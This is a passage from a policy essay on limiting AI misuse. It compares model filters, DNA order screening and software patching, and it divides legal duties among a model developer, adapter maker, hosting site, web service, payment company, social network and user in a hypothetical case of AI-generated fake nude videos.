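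Such a measure does more good than a change to one model if it prevents a larger share of all attempts to obtain a dangerous sequence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer's model is used in 20 percent of attempts. A filter on that model stops 60 percent of those, but 30 percent of the people it stops succeed with another model. The filter therefore prevents 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 8.4 percent, of all attempts.

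Suppose that DNA companies receiving 80 percent of the dangerous orders screen them and catch 90 percent, but half of the customers they refuse find a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening then prevents 36 percent of the dangerous sales (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5). If the law made every supplier screen equally well, and refused customers had nowhere else to go, screening would prevent 90 percent. As with image models, most of the gain comes from covering all the suppliers.

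Screening also has gaps, because a customer can split an order between companies and some laboratories have benchtop machines that make DNA. The filter is therefore still worth having, particularly since a mistake in biology could do great harm.

Software patching is the equivalent for hacking. Once a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, no attacker can use that flaw against them, with or without AI. Unlike a person misusing a model, the customer wants the update to work. Patching is the better measure against the attacks of autumn 2026, nearly all of which ordinary good practice would have stopped. It is weaker where organisations can't update quickly, such as hospitals with old equipment, and a published fix can point attackers to the flaw in machines that haven't yet been updated.

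Fake nudes have no such bottleneck. The offender needs only a photograph and a computer, and the harm may be done as soon as he shows the result to a few people. Social networks can block known images, but only after someone sees and reports them. Changing the model and making altered versions of it hard to find therefore matter more here than in hacking or biology.

### Dividing the duties in one case

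Suppose a company releases a video model. A modifier trains an adapter that makes the model undress women in photographs, and uploads it to a hosting site. A web service runs the adapter for paying customers. A man uses the service on a photograph of a colleague and posts the video on a social network. A reasonable division of duties would look like this:

| Party | Before the harm | Once someone reports it | Penalty for failing |
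|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Filter sexual content from the training data, test a copy fine-tuned for this misuse, and publish the results | Warn hosting sites and correct the next release | Regulatory fine, or damages for a careless omission |
| Modifier | Do not make or publish the adapter | Withdraw it and identify known copies | Prosecution and damages |
| Hosting site | Ban such adapters explicitly and check uploads against shared hashes | Remove the adapter and its copies, and ban repeat uploaders | Regulatory fine |
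| Web service | Do not offer the tool | Shut it down and keep records for the police | Large fine, prosecution and damages |
| Payment company | Refuse services that openly sell illegal images | Stop payments after an official notice | Regulatory fine |
| Social network | Provide an easy way to complain | Remove the video and identical copies within 48 hours | Regulatory fine |
| User | Do not make or share the video | Delete it | Prosecution and damages |

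The woman should be able to claim first from the user, the modifier and the web service, because all three acted for the purpose of making such videos. The hosting site's liability should depend on what it knew. It should also pay something if it left the adapter up for five months after several complaints, but not if it had never seen the file and removed it within a day of the first complaint.

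Whether the original developer should answer for the misuse depends on what it did before release. If it filtered the training data well, and the modifier used thousands of pornographic videos to restore the missing ability, the developer has probably met its duty, even though the abuse happened. If it trained on pornography without checking what people could do with the model, the adapter may have needed little more than a few examples, and the developer should answer for making the modifier's work so easy.

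If the man had downloaded the adapter and made the video at home, the web service and the payment company would not have been involved. The hosting site could have helped prevent the video only by removing the adapter before he found it. If he had trained the adapter himself and shown the video only to friends, the hosting site and the social network would not have been involved either. Apart from the man himself, only the original developer could then have made the video harder to produce.
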